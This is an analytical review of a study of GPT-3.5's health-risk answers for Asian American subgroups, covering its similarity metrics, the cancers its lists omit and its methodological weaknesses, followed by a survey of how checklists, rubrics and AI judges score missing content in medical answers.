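Statisticians disagree about whether this gives rare categories too much influence. Greenacre (2011), in *The contributions of rare objects in correspondence analysis*, argued that it usually does not. His main example was a table of 92 sea-floor species around a North Sea oil platform. The ten rarest species each contributed less than 0.5% to the resulting map, because a species that is rare everywhere seldom produces a large difference between two sites. He made an exception for a species concentrated at one site where hardly anything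 else lives.

That exception could matter more for the health answers. If all 22 labels have equal weight, a cluster with only 2% of topics overall could hold 44% of one group's topics, provided no other group had any in that cluster, and that group's distance would then be very large. The researchers do not report how much each cluster contributed to the distances, so this is only a possibility.

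### Which answers were close to the general one

The table gives the results for 12 of the 21 subgroups. A high tau, or a low number on any of the other three measures, means that the answers for a subgroup were similar to those for Asian Americans.

| Subgroup | Kendall's tau | Cosine distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distance after correspondence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
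| Taiwanese | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Vietnamese | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Filipino | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Laotian | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Hmong | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Burmese | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| Sri Lankan | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 2.04 |
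| Indian | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese, Taiwanese and Korean Americans were close to the reference on all four measures, which makes this the most dependable result. Its answers about Hmong and Burmese Americans were fairly far from the reference on all four.

GPT-3.5's answers about Filipinos ranked differently depending on the measure. They had the largest distance after correspondence analysis and the fourth-largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their tau was in the middle of the 21 subgroups and their cosine distance was the seventh smallest. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues list Filipinos among the groups with some of the largest distances "across all metrics", but the paper's tau and cosine figures do not support this.

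For other groups, too, similarity to the general answer depends on the measure. Indian answers had the lowest tau but the third-smallest cosine distance. This may be because GPT-3.5 covered much the same subjects for Indian Americans as for Asian Americans in general but mentioned the shared conditions with different frequencies. Bangladeshi answers were close to the general answer by Jensen–Shannon divergence but among the farthest by cosine distance. Japanese answers were close on every measure except correspondence analysis.

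The researchers also grouped the subgroups by similarity and concluded that the pattern followed geography, though it did so only loosely. The version based on correspondence analysis grouped Malaysian and Indonesian answers with Bangladeshi, Indian, Pakistani and Sri Lankan ones. It placed Mongolian and Nepalese answers in another group with Vietnamese, Thai, Laotian, Cambodian, Hmong, Burmese and Bhutanese ones. Typical topics in the second group included dental health, access to care and finding interpreters. These have more to do with immigrants' circumstances than with a region of Asia, so geography may not best describe what the answers had in common.

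### What similarity can and cannot show

The distances show that when someone asks GPT-3.5 this question as an "Asian American", the answer is closer to the one it would give a Chinese or Taiwanese American than to the one it would give a Hmong or Burmese American. Using the broad label instead of a specific one therefore changes the answer more for Hmong and Burmese Americans.

It is less clear why the answers for "Asian American" resembled those for Chinese Americans. GPT-3.5 may treat "Asian American" as roughly meaning East Asian, perhaps because many texts use the term that way. Or it may give a standard list of common conditions for both groups. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same question about "an American" or with no group at all. If those answers had also been close to the Chinese American ones, the standard list would be the better explanation.

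The paper also reports no baseline for random variation. Two sets of 1,000 answers to the same prompt would differ slightly. Splitting the Asian American answers in half and comparing the halves would have shown how large a distance can arise by chance. Without that check, it is hard to know whether a cosine distance of 0.10 for Chinese answers is a real difference.

None of these measures uses data about disease, so they cannot show whether an answer matches a group's real health risks. For example, the answers for Korean Americans were among the closest to the reference, with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence of all, yet Korean Americans have an unusually high rate of stomach cancer. An answer that took this into account would probably have been less similar to the general one.

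A large distance also doesn't prove that an answer is good. The Hmong list differed from the Asian American list partly because it included refugee trauma, food insecurity and traditional medicine, which may be useful additions, but it still left out cervical cancer. The Indonesian and Malaysian lists included dengue fever, a mosquito-borne infection that people mostly catch in the tropics. GPT-3.5 may have drawn on text about those countries rather than about Americans with family origins there. Including dengue would increase the distance without making the answer more useful to someone in Ohio.

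### Length, number of conditions and diversity

The researchers also compared individual answers by number of words, number of distinct conditions and Simpson's diversity. For each measure, they calculated the average difference between a subgroup's answers and the Asian American answers. They used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups and sets a stricter standard for each comparison because there are so many. The table shows 12 subgroups, with a dagger next to each statistically significant difference.

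| Subgroup | Words | Conditions | Simpson's diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | +35.1† | +1.18† | −0.0002 |
| Pakistani | +27.7† | +0.65† | −0.0004 |
| Sri Lankan | +18.8† | +0.51† | −0.0002 |
| Filipino | +17.2† | +0.26† | −0.0015† |
| Nepalese | +17.1† | −0.18 | −0.0022† |
| Malaysian | +12.1† | −0.24 | −0.0033† |
| Chinese | −3.2 | +0.08 | +0.0007 |
| Burmese | −4.5 | −0.82† | −0.0023† |
| Korean | −5.7 | −0.48† | −0.0011† |
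| Hmong | −7.5 | −0.59† | −0.0013† |
| Vietnamese | −19.0† | −0.63† | −0.0012† |
| Laotian | −22.3† | −0.66† | −0.0006 |

Laotian and Vietnamese Americans were the only subgroups whose answers were significantly shorter than the reference answers. The researchers do not give the average length of an Asian American answer, so it is unclear whether a difference of 22 words is proportionally large. Answers for these two subgroups also listed fewer conditions. The Laotian difference of −0.66 conditions per answer is equivalent to two out of every three answers listing one condition fewer. Across all 21 subgroups, ten had significantly fewer conditions per answer than the reference and five had significantly more.

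The answers for the Nepalese and Malaysian groups were longer than the reference but listed no more conditions, so the extra text must have described conditions or given advice. Where the number of conditions did rise, the count alone does not show whether the added one was a disease unusually common in the subgroup or another general item such as "healthy weight".

Answers about Hmong people had 0.59 fewer conditions on average than answers about Asian Americans, but the combined Hmong list had 40 conditions, compared with 25 for Asian Americans. GPT-3.5's answers apparently varied more when it was asked about Hmong people, and someone who asks once sees only one of those answers.

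#### Why the diversity differences are tiny

Simpson's diversity measures how evenly an answer divides its text among conditions. In its usual form, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of the text about the first condition, p₂ the share about the second, and so on for all k conditions. The researchers based these shares on the length of the sentences that mention each condition. An answer that gives ten conditions equal space has a diversity of 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90. With nine conditions, the figure is about 0.889.

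Eight subgroups had significantly lower diversity than the reference, and none had significantly higher diversity. But the largest difference, for Malaysian answers, was only 0.0033. If an answer covered ten conditions equally, giving one of them about 15% of the text instead of 10% and dividing the rest equally would lower its diversity by about that much. Covering nine conditions equally instead of ten would lower it by 0.011, more than three times as much.

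No reader would notice a difference this small, but it can be statistically significant because there were 1,000 answers per group. Significance means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough answers even a trivial difference will be significant. This difference is also in how evenly an answer covers its conditions, so it doesn't show whether the answer includes the right ones.

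Some of the researchers' summaries go further than these results. The researchers describe the Burmese, Laotian and Vietnamese answers as consistently lower on all three measures, but only the Vietnamese answers were significantly lower on all three. They also describe the Filipino answers as more diverse, but the diversity of those answers was significantly below the reference. They may have meant that the Filipino answers were longer and included slightly more conditions.

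### Possible explanations that the study did not test

To explain these patterns, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues suggest that information about Indian, Pakistani and Sri Lankan Americans is easier to find because of population size, familiarity with English and cultural closeness among the groups. They also suggest that language barriers may limit the information available in English about East Asian groups. They did not test any of these explanations.

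A subgroup's population size does not explain the results well. Vietnamese Americans far outnumber Sri Lankan Americans, but GPT-3.5 wrote shorter answers with fewer conditions for Vietnamese Americans and longer answers with more conditions for Sri Lankan Americans. The answers for Chinese Americans, one of the largest subgroups, were about as long as the reference answers.

Familiarity with English fits somewhat better, since Indian, Pakistani and Filipino answers were all longer than the reference. A language barrier might also explain why Korean and Japanese answers had fewer conditions, but Chinese and Taiwanese answers should then have had fewer too, and neither differed significantly from the reference on that count.

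Some of the differences may also have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to associate a label with one prominent subject, such as refugee trauma, might write more about that subject and list fewer others. Testing any of these explanations would require comparing the answers with the amount and content of training text about each subgroup, and OpenAI has not released GPT-3.5's training data.

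## Which cancers the GPT-3.5 answers left out, and how firm that finding is

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues listed the health conditions in GPT-3.5's 1,000 answers for each group and compared the lists with medical literature to see whether the answers matched the group's health risks. They concluded that GPT-3.5 covered common conditions well and included some subgroup-specific ones, but missed several cancers in the groups most affected by them.

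The researchers are probably right that GPT-3.5 gave these cancers little prominence. It is much less certain that the answers never mentioned them, because the researchers checked only a small part of each answer for conditions.

### How the researchers built and checked the lists

Most of the answers were numbered lists in which each item had a heading, a colon and a description. The researchers used a text-matching rule to extract the words between the number and the colon, then counted how often each heading occurred in a group's answers.

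GPT-3.5 worded the same idea in many ways, so three people compiled a table of synonyms by hand from the headings. For example, they treated "health care disparities" and "disparities in healthcare" as one entry but kept "preventive care" and "limited preventive care" apart because the meanings differ. After merging the synonyms, the researchers dropped every condition with a count below five.

That cut-off does little to weaken the finding. Five mentions in 1,000 answers is 0.5%, and a heading that turned up only four times very likely had a true frequency below about 1%, so a person who asks once would almost never see it.

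For the conditions that remained, the researchers asked Google's Gemini whether each one was "more common among" the group in question. Gemini could use Google search and had to give a reason for its answer. People then used that reason to look for a reliable source.

This check has several weaknesses. The question to Gemini did not name a comparison group, so "more common" could mean more common than among White people, other Asian Americans or everyone else. The lists also include many entries that are not diseases, such as "physical activity", "healthy lifestyle choices" and "access to healthcare". It is unclear what it would mean to confirm that physical activity is "more common" among Hmong Americans.

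The 22 lists have 668 entries. The researchers discuss examples they judged accurate but do not report how many entries passed their check. The check applies only to conditions that GPT-3.5 named, so it could detect a false claim about Hmong Americans but not the omission of cervical cancer. The researchers had to look for omissions separately.

### What the answers captured

Some conditions appeared for nearly every group, including diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure, hepatitis B, cancer, obesity and mental health problems. GPT-3.5 also named some problems for particular subgroups:

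- Trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were on the Bhutanese, Burmese, Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian lists, all groups in which many families came to the United States as refugees.
- "Aging and longevity", rheumatoid arthritis and Alzheimer's disease were on the Okinawan list and no other.
- Gallbladder disease and metabolic syndrome, a combination of problems such as high blood sugar and high blood pressure, were on the Indian list and no other.

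So the content of GPT-3.5's lists changed with the subgroup named. The model had learned associations between subgroups and health problems, and naming a subgroup was enough to elicit some of them.

But the medical support for these examples is uneven. The researchers cite a study of medics in conflict zones in eastern Myanmar for trauma among Burmese Americans, and a 2003 article on gallbladder cancer in an Indian medical journal for gallbladder disease. Neither is about people living in the United States. The researchers also say GPT-3.5 captured metabolic syndrome in "the South Asian groups", but the Bangladeshi, Pakistani, Sri Lankan and Nepalese lists do not include it.

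### What was missing

The researchers name four kinds of cancer that they did not find on particular subgroups' lists, although medical sources link the cancers to those subgroups. The table's last column gives broader entries under which GPT-3.5 might have mentioned each cancer.

| Cancer reported missing | Subgroups | Broader entries that might have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical | Hmong, Vietnamese, Cambodian | Cancer; reproductive health (Hmong and Cambodian lists); preventive care (Hmong list) |
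| Stomach | Korean, Japanese | Cancer |
| Liver | Laotian, Vietnamese, Cambodian | Cancer; hepatitis B; liver health |
| HER2-positive breast | Korean, Filipina, Vietnamese, Chinese | Cancer |

The Asian American list includes "cancer", "hepatitis B" and "liver health". For each subgroup, the researchers printed only the conditions that were not already on that list, so a reader can't confirm that, say, the Korean list included "cancer". The researchers do write that cancer and hepatitis B appeared for nearly all groups.

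These gaps appeared even though the prompt named the subgroup. GPT-3.5 left out stomach cancer when the researchers asked about Korean Americans rather than "Asian Americans", so asking a more specific question was not enough to fix the omission. Naming the subgroup in the question, known as disaggregated prompting, brought up trauma for Hmong Americans but apparently not cervical cancer.

The prompt did not state the person's sex, so cervical and breast cancer are a slightly unfair test. There is less reason to include cervical cancer in a list for any Hmong American than in a list for a Hmong woman. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hmong list did include "maternal health". The objection does not apply to stomach and liver cancer, which affect both sexes.

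The researchers are also inconsistent about how complete the omissions were. They describe stomach cancer as "notably absent" for Japanese Americans, but cervical cancer among Hmong women and liver cancer among Vietnamese Americans as "often missing". They say information on cervical cancer in Vietnamese and Cambodian women is "not consistently or clearly presented". The last two descriptions suggest that GPT-3.5 sometimes did mention these cancers. The researchers give no frequencies, so readers can't tell whether "often" means 60% of answers or 99%.

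### The 63% overlap

The researchers also found that, on average, 63% of each subgroup's list was on the Asian American list. They take this as a sign that GPT-3.5 described more than half of each group's conditions in general terms.

One figure behind this average is impossible, because the published table has 26 conditions for Vietnamese Americans but 29 shared with the Asian American list. Six conditions on the printed Vietnamese list are not on the Asian American list, which leaves 20 shared. The p-value for the Vietnamese ranking, 0.0031, also fits 20 and not 29, so the 29 is almost certainly a typing or counting mistake.

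Correcting the Vietnamese figure from 29 to 20 only lowers the average of the 21 subgroups' shares from 66% to 64%. The researchers' 63% matches neither average, but it does match the share for all subgroup lists combined, 406 of 643 entries, if the Vietnamese figure is 20. A smaller discrepancy is that the printed lists for the Chinese, Filipino, Laotian, Nepalese and Thai groups are each one entry shorter than the table implies. Either the counts are slightly off or the researchers left an entry out of each list.

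A bigger problem is what the percentage means. It depends heavily on the length of the list:

| Subgroup | Conditions on its list | Shared with the Asian American list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Korean | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Japanese | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Burmese | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Hmong | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The Filipino and Burmese lists each share the same number of conditions with the Asian American list, and their percentages differ only because the Burmese list is longer. The Asian American list has just 25 conditions, so a list of 40 could overlap with it by at most 62.5%, even if it contained all 25.

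A good subgroup-specific answer still includes the common conditions, so a high overlap is not in itself a fault. Adding stomach cancer to GPT-3.5's Korean list would have made the answer much more useful but lowered the overlap only from 76% to 73%.

In another respect, the 63% figure makes the answers look more specific than they were, because it counts even vague entries as different if they are not on the Asian American list. For example, "infectious diseases" is on 19 of the 21 subgroup lists but not on the Asian American one, so it counts as different 19 times.

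The number of conditions found on only one list is more informative. The researchers counted 14 among the 643 subgroup entries, and 13 subgroups had none. Even some of the 14 are general, such as "healthy lifestyle choices" for Hmong Americans and "injuries and accidents" for Korean Americans. These results support the researchers' broader point that GPT-3.5 mostly reused the same headings, but they do not show which diseases it should have added.

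### The pattern matched only headings

The most serious objection to the finding that the answers omitted cancers is that the text pattern ignored everything after the colon. The examples below are invented but follow the format the researchers describe.

| Item in an answer | What the pattern would record |
|---|---|
| Diabetes: Korean Americans may develop it at a lower body weight. | Diabetes |
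| Cancer: Risks include liver and stomach cancer. | Cancer |
| Reproductive health: Regular Pap tests can prevent cervical cancer. | Reproductive health |

A Korean American who received the second item would have learned about stomach cancer, and a Hmong woman who received the third would have learned about cervical cancer and the test for it, but the researchers would have counted both cancers as missing.

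The pattern also accepted only letters and spaces. It could not have recorded "HER2", which contains a digit, so the absence of HER2-positive breast cancer from every list isn't evidence that GPT-3.5 failed to mention it. But the pattern would have matched the heading "breast cancer", which isn't on any of the printed lists either.

The researchers' own topic analysis, which used whole sentences, gives some reason to think that the descriptions contained more than the headings. The cluster most closely associated with the Filipino answers has "breast", "colorectal", "lung" and "cancer" among its main words, yet the researchers conclude that breast cancer was "still absent" from the Filipino health profiles. Another cluster, associated with the Sri Lankan answers, includes "stomach", "breast", "colorectal" and "prostate".

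These clusters combine sentences from all 22 groups, so the word "breast" may have come mainly from answers about other groups. The clusters show that GPT-3.5 wrote about specific cancers somewhere in the 22,000 answers, though almost none of these cancers appear on the lists. The absence of "cervical" and "liver" from the main words of the printed clusters is only weak evidence that the answers left those cancers out, because the researchers printed just ten words per cluster and only the few clusters closest to each group.

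Anyone with the original answers could largely settle the matter by searching their full text for "cervical". The researchers' conclusion would hold if the word appeared in 2 of the 1,000 Hmong answers, but would be wrong if it appeared in 600.

### Merging synonyms could have hidden a cancer

A cancer that GPT-3.5 used as a heading could still have disappeared when the researchers merged synonyms. If they treated "stomach cancer" as a version of "cancer", the list would no longer include the specific name. The paper does not include the table of synonyms, so readers cannot check this.

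The lists themselves give mixed evidence. The only specific cancer on any of them is hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, on the Chinese list. It seems likely that "breast cancer" or "liver cancer" was a heading in at least five of the 1,000 answers for at least one group. One explanation for their absence is that the researchers merged the plainer names into "cancer" and left the technical one alone.

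On the other hand, they seem to have been cautious about merging terms elsewhere. The Asian American list has separate entries for "heart diseases", "cardiovascular disease" and "cardiovascular issues", and the Hmong list has both "health disparities" and "healthcare disparities". So they might well have listed stomach cancer separately from cancer in general.

GPT-3.5 gave liver cancer its own heading at least five times for Chinese Americans. The term is not on the lists for Vietnamese, Laotian and Cambodian Americans, who have higher rates of the disease. If merging does not explain the difference, GPT-3.5 had the relevant information but linked it to the wrong subgroup, or at least not to the subgroups that needed it most.

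### A looser standard for hits than for misses

The researchers accepted broad entries as evidence that GPT-3.5 had captured a condition. They took "gallbladder disease" to reflect a raised risk of gallbladder cancer among people of Indian origin, although most gallbladder disease is not cancer. They also said the answers reflected that liver health is a bigger concern among Asian Americans, and cited the 2018 study by Pham and colleagues on liver cancer in California.

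In its discussion of omissions, the paper cites the same study as evidence that liver cancer was missing. It therefore treats "liver health" as specific enough to count as a success for Asian Americans in general but not for Vietnamese Americans.

A stricter standard may be justified in the second comparison, because Vietnamese Americans have a much higher risk of liver cancer than the average Asian American, and "liver health" does not convey that. But the researchers do not give this reason or use the same standard throughout. Under a consistently lenient standard, liver cancer would probably not count as missing, while a consistently strict one would add gallbladder cancer to the omissions.

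They also write that information about liver cancer in Southeast Asian groups is harder for English speakers to find because it is often in Chinese-language sources. They give no evidence for this, and the study they cite for the rates appeared in English in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*.

### Twelve examples and no recall rate

The most useful measure for a study of omissions would be recall, the share of conditions on a checklist that an answer mentions. Calculating it requires a checklist for each subgroup, written before anyone reads the answers. The researchers instead looked for known risks that were missing and reported examples.

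*Cancer health disparities in racial/ethnic minorities in the United States*, a review by Zavala and colleagues, served as the reference for identifying cancers that GPT-3.5 left out. It has sections on eight types of cancer but none on cervical cancer, so the best-known example, cervical cancer among Hmong women, must have come from another source. Zavala and colleagues describe their review as not exhaustive. Because it covers only cancer, it could not show whether GPT-3.5 left out an important heart, lung or kidney problem.

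The researchers also did not cover everything in the review by Zavala and colleagues, which draws attention to lung cancer among East Asian women who have never smoked. They do not report whether GPT-3.5 mentioned this cancer for Chinese, Japanese or Korean Americans. It would have been a good test, because people who have never smoked have little reason to think of lung cancer.

The study lists 12 omissions, each pairing a cancer with a subgroup, in 8 of the 21 subgroups. Recall calculated from this list would be zero because it contains only misses. Adding successes, such as trauma among Cambodian Americans, would raise recall by an amount that depends on how many successes and misses someone chose to include. The study therefore cannot support a claim such as "GPT-3.5 omits most subgroup-specific diseases", or show that omissions are worse for Hmong Americans than for Korean Americans.

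There may be too little research to judge whether the answers were complete for the other 13 subgroups, for which there are no examples of omissions. *Breaking down the Dyslipidemia–Stroke Relationship in Southeast Asian American Subgroups*, a 2025 review of cholesterol problems and stroke, found a lack of separate data on Thai, Cambodian, Hmong, Laotian and Burmese Americans. Most of the research on heart disease and stroke in Southeast Asian groups concerned Filipino and Vietnamese Americans, and much of it came from single states or regions. No one could write a reliable checklist of heart risks for Burmese Americans from that research, so neither researchers nor patients would notice if an answer left one out.

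### How well each omission holds up

The four cancers are not equally affected by these objections.

Stomach cancer among Korean Americans is the most convincing case. The subgroup's risk is well documented, and it does not matter that the prompt didn't specify sex. The Korean list has six entries that the Asian American list lacks: two on mental health, plus smoking, diet and nutrition, eye health, and injuries and accidents. Smoking and diet are relevant to stomach cancer, but neither heading would lead a reader to ask about *H. pylori* or an endoscopy. The main doubt is whether GPT-3.5 mentioned the stomach in its descriptions under "cancer". The same omission for Japanese Americans is less important, since their risk is closer to the Asian American average in recent data.

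Cervical cancer among Hmong women matters more for prevention because screening works so well, but the evidence that GPT-3.5 left it out is weaker. The Hmong list has 24 entries that the Asian American list lacks. The most frequent is "reproductive health", and "preventive care" and "immunization and vaccination" are also among them. Pap tests or the HPV vaccine could have been mentioned under any of these three, though the text under "reproductive health" could equally have been about pregnancy and family planning.

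**Liver cancer among Southeast Asian Americans** is only a partial omission, because the answers for nearly all groups included hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer among Southeast Asian Americans. An answer that mentions hepatitis B can prompt a Vietnamese American to get a blood test, even if it doesn't mention cancer. But listing hepatitis B as one of ten items does not convey how urgent the test is.

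**HER2-positive breast cancer** adds almost nothing to the case, because the pattern could not have recorded the name and knowing about the subtype would not change what a healthy woman should do. Korean women had the highest share of HER2-positive tumours, at 36%, in one Californian study cited in *Differences in the distribution of HER2-positive breast tumors according to ethnicity*, a 2025 review. Breast cancer of any kind is missing from the list of headings, which would be a better example if merging had not caused it.

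The evidence supports a narrower finding than the one the researchers state. When someone named a subgroup and asked GPT-3.5 what to worry about, the headings in its answers were mostly general, and the cancers most distinctive of that subgroup seldom or never had their own heading. This still matters because people skim lists, and a person who already expects to read about cancer may not notice the word "stomach" in the middle of a sentence. But the finding is about prominence, and the study leaves open how often the answers omitted these cancers altogether.

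### No repeat on a newer model

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the published version of the paper, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and leave others to future research. GPT-3.5 was already old when they collected the answers in autumn 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

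Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so a current model may well name stomach cancer for Korean Americans straight away. But GPT-3.5's entry on hepatocellular carcinoma suggests that its problem was at least partly in how it selected items for a short list, not only that it lacked the information. Newer models could have the same problem to a lesser degree, and it would take a test to establish whether they have improved.

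A repeat of the study could use fewer than 1,000 answers per group. If a model mentions a disease in 5% of its answers, the chance of never seeing it in 100 answers is only about 0.6% (0.95^100). The prompt could drop the confusing second sentence and, in one version, state the person's sex. Most importantly, the researchers would search the whole of each answer and record whether each disease appeared in a heading, only in a description, or nowhere.

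## How missing content is scored: checklists, rubrics and AI judges

Whether GPT-3.5 left stomach cancer out of its answers about Korean Americans depends partly on the scoring method. A scorer can look up a false statement, but must decide what a complete answer would contain before scoring an omission.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) separates two judgements in scoring missing content, whether a piece of information matters enough to include and whether the text covers it. Two doctors might agree that an answer never mentions stomach cancer but disagree about whether it should have.

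### Recall against a checklist

A researcher using a checklist decides in advance which conditions an answer should mention. Recall is the share of those conditions that the answer mentions, so three out of four gives 75%. With many answers to the same question, the researcher can also calculate recall for a single condition, as the share of answers that mention it.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers about Vietnamese Americans and checks them for four conditions. The numbers are invented.

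| Condition | Answers with it in a heading | Answers that mention it anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 95 | 98 |
| High blood pressure | 90 | 94 |
| Hepatitis B | 75 | 84 |
| Liver cancer | 2 | 60 |
| Average recall | 65.5% | 84% |

Recall for liver cancer is 2% if the researcher reads only the headings, as in the GPT-3.5 study, and 60% if they read the full text. Chance cannot explain this gap, since 2 answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and 60 in 100 with a true rate of about 50–69%. Both figures are correct, but the 2% is how often answers featured liver cancer prominently, and the 60% is how often they mentioned it at all.

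The average is less useful than either because the three common conditions raise it. Going by headings, it is 65.5%, which looks passable even though the condition most distinctive of Vietnamese Americans almost never appears.

The researcher also needs rules for what counts as a mention. A search for "liver cancer" would miss "hepatocellular carcinoma" but wrongly count "liver cancer is rare in this group". Longer answers also tend to score higher on recall. A list of 300 diseases would have perfect recall and be useless, so a test needs to limit length or penalize irrelevant items.

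### Choosing and weighting the conditions

Some omissions matter more than others, so a researcher can give each condition a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the conditions an answer mentions, divided by the total weight of all conditions on the checklist.

The choice of weights can greatly change an answer's score. Suppose a checklist for Hmong women has three conditions, with invented lifetime risks of 60% for high blood pressure, 35% for diabetes and 3% for cervical cancer. An answer mentions only the first two. If the weights are the lifetime risks, its recall is 95/98, or 97%. With equal weights, it is 67%. If the researcher gives cervical cancer three times the weight of each of the others, because it can kill and screening can prevent it, recall falls to 40%.

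If a checklist weights diseases only by absolute risk, leaving out a subgroup-specific disease barely lowers the score. Weighting only by relative risk gives too much weight to rare diseases, since a disease that is ten times as common in a subgroup may still affect almost nobody. A reasonable compromise is to list only diseases above a minimum absolute risk, then weight them by how serious they are and whether the person can do anything about them. Stomach cancer would get a high weight for Korean Americans, who can ask for an *H. pylori* test. HER2-positive breast cancer would get a low weight because advice about mammograms already covers it.

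Grades of seriousness need written definitions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models grade how much particular facts mattered in notes about medical consultations. Without written criteria, two models' grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, kappa was 0.66, though that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of facts. A clinician from outside the study later applied the criteria to 12 findings, matching the existing grade for nine and coming within one grade for the other three.

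A checklist taken from one doctor's ideal answer could have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection for which they give a breakdown, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts.

### Three rubrics and what they measure

Researchers have scored health answers for bias or tailoring more often than for recall. An answer can score well on bias and tailoring rubrics and still leave out an important disease, so these rubrics don't test for subgroup omissions, though they can appear to.

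#### EquityMedQA

EquityMedQA is a collection of 4,619 health questions in seven datasets, most of them designed to provoke biased answers. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used it to test Med-PaLM 2, an early medical model from Google. Physicians and health equity experts checked the answers for six kinds of bias.

Three of the six dimensions of bias in Pfohl and colleagues' rubric involve missing content. An answer can exclude information or experiences relevant to some groups, leave out social causes of a health gap, or give one group less information than another. They give the example of exclusion in an answer about incontinence that focuses on women who have given birth and omits forms that affect men and other women.

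The health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. The raters probably missed some bias, however. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. A missing disease would probably have been harder to notice than this stated claim, because the raters had no list of what each answer should contain and typically spent about a minute on each item.

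One part of the rubric suits subgroup questions well. Raters compared the answers to two questions that differed only in a detail such as race or location, and first decided whether the *ideal* answers should differ. This matters because a difference between two groups' answers can be either a fault or what each group needs.

When raters thought two questions should have the same ideal answer, they reported bias more often if Med-PaLM 2's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the actual answers had no clear relationship to how often they reported bias. The method was apparently better at finding unjustified differences than at finding where a justified difference was missing. Pfohl and colleagues also used one fixed prompt and did not sample repeatedly, so they could not measure how often an omission occurred.

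#### The dry-eye tailoring scale

Wu, Paliath-Pathiyal and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLMs in Dry Eye Syndrome Healthcare Information*, asked five chatbots what a 62-year-old with painful, dry, red eyes should do. They varied only the patient's race and sex, which gave eight profiles, and asked each chatbot once per profile. ChatGPT-4.5 then scored how well each answer fitted the patient's group:

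- 0 for generic advice
- 1 for very little attention to the group
- 2 for mentioning health disparities without details
- 3 for specific details such as diet, known health risks for the group or barriers to care

Gemini had the highest average score (2.5), followed by Grok (2.3), ChatGPT (1.8), Claude (1.3) and Meta AI (0.5). With only eight answers per chatbot, the gap between Gemini and Grok means little, but the gap between Gemini and Meta AI is large. Eye specialists also reviewed the answers, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with ChatGPT's scores.

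An answer can score 3 for a comment about diet without naming the disease that matters most. This likely happened with Grok's answers for Black patients in the study. They scored 3, but a separate table of keywords shows that they did not mention a group of causes that included uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) and autoimmune disease. The researchers single out this omission because many African Americans have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease linked to dry eye.

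The keyword table is a crude checklist, but it is more useful than the tailoring scores for finding omissions. Because it covers only one answer per profile, it cannot show whether Grok usually left these causes out or did so once by chance.

#### HealMed's item on demographic applicability

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.5 scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including completeness and safety. It also marked whether each answer contained demographic bias, stereotyping, or advice that might be unsuitable or unsafe for relevant groups of patients. This check did not count towards the overall score.

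The rate of such problems was below 3% in every group of languages. This is reassuring about stereotypes and unsuitable advice, but it does not show that answers rarely omit subgroup-specific diseases, because the item covers only what an answer contains. If a list for a Hmong woman left out cervical cancer but contained no stereotype or unsafe advice, GPT-5.5 could correctly mark it as having no problem.

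The completeness score comes closer to measuring omissions, but GPT-5.5 assigned it with the help of an expert-checked reference answer. If that answer also left out cervical cancer, GPT-5.5 would be less likely to lower the score.

Its scores also matched those of medical experts more closely in some languages than in others. In Thai, 95.6% of its overall scores were within one point of the experts' scores, compared with 64.4% in Japanese. It rated the completeness of the Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did on average. In one example, it took points off a broadly correct answer about DNA sequencing for not comparing specific technologies. An AI judge that has a reference answer to compare against can be stricter than a person about missing detail.

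### Why AI judges miss omissions

Without such a reference, AI judges do much worse. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues studied them on notes like those produced by AI scribes, software that drafts a doctor's note from a conversation with a patient. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one copy containing a single planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

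They then measured how often an AI judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the correct note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the results were 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for missing ones. Two of the versions showed the same gap when the researchers ran them on a Gemini model. On a different clinical task, DeLucia and colleagues also found that AI judges did little better than chance at assessing completeness.

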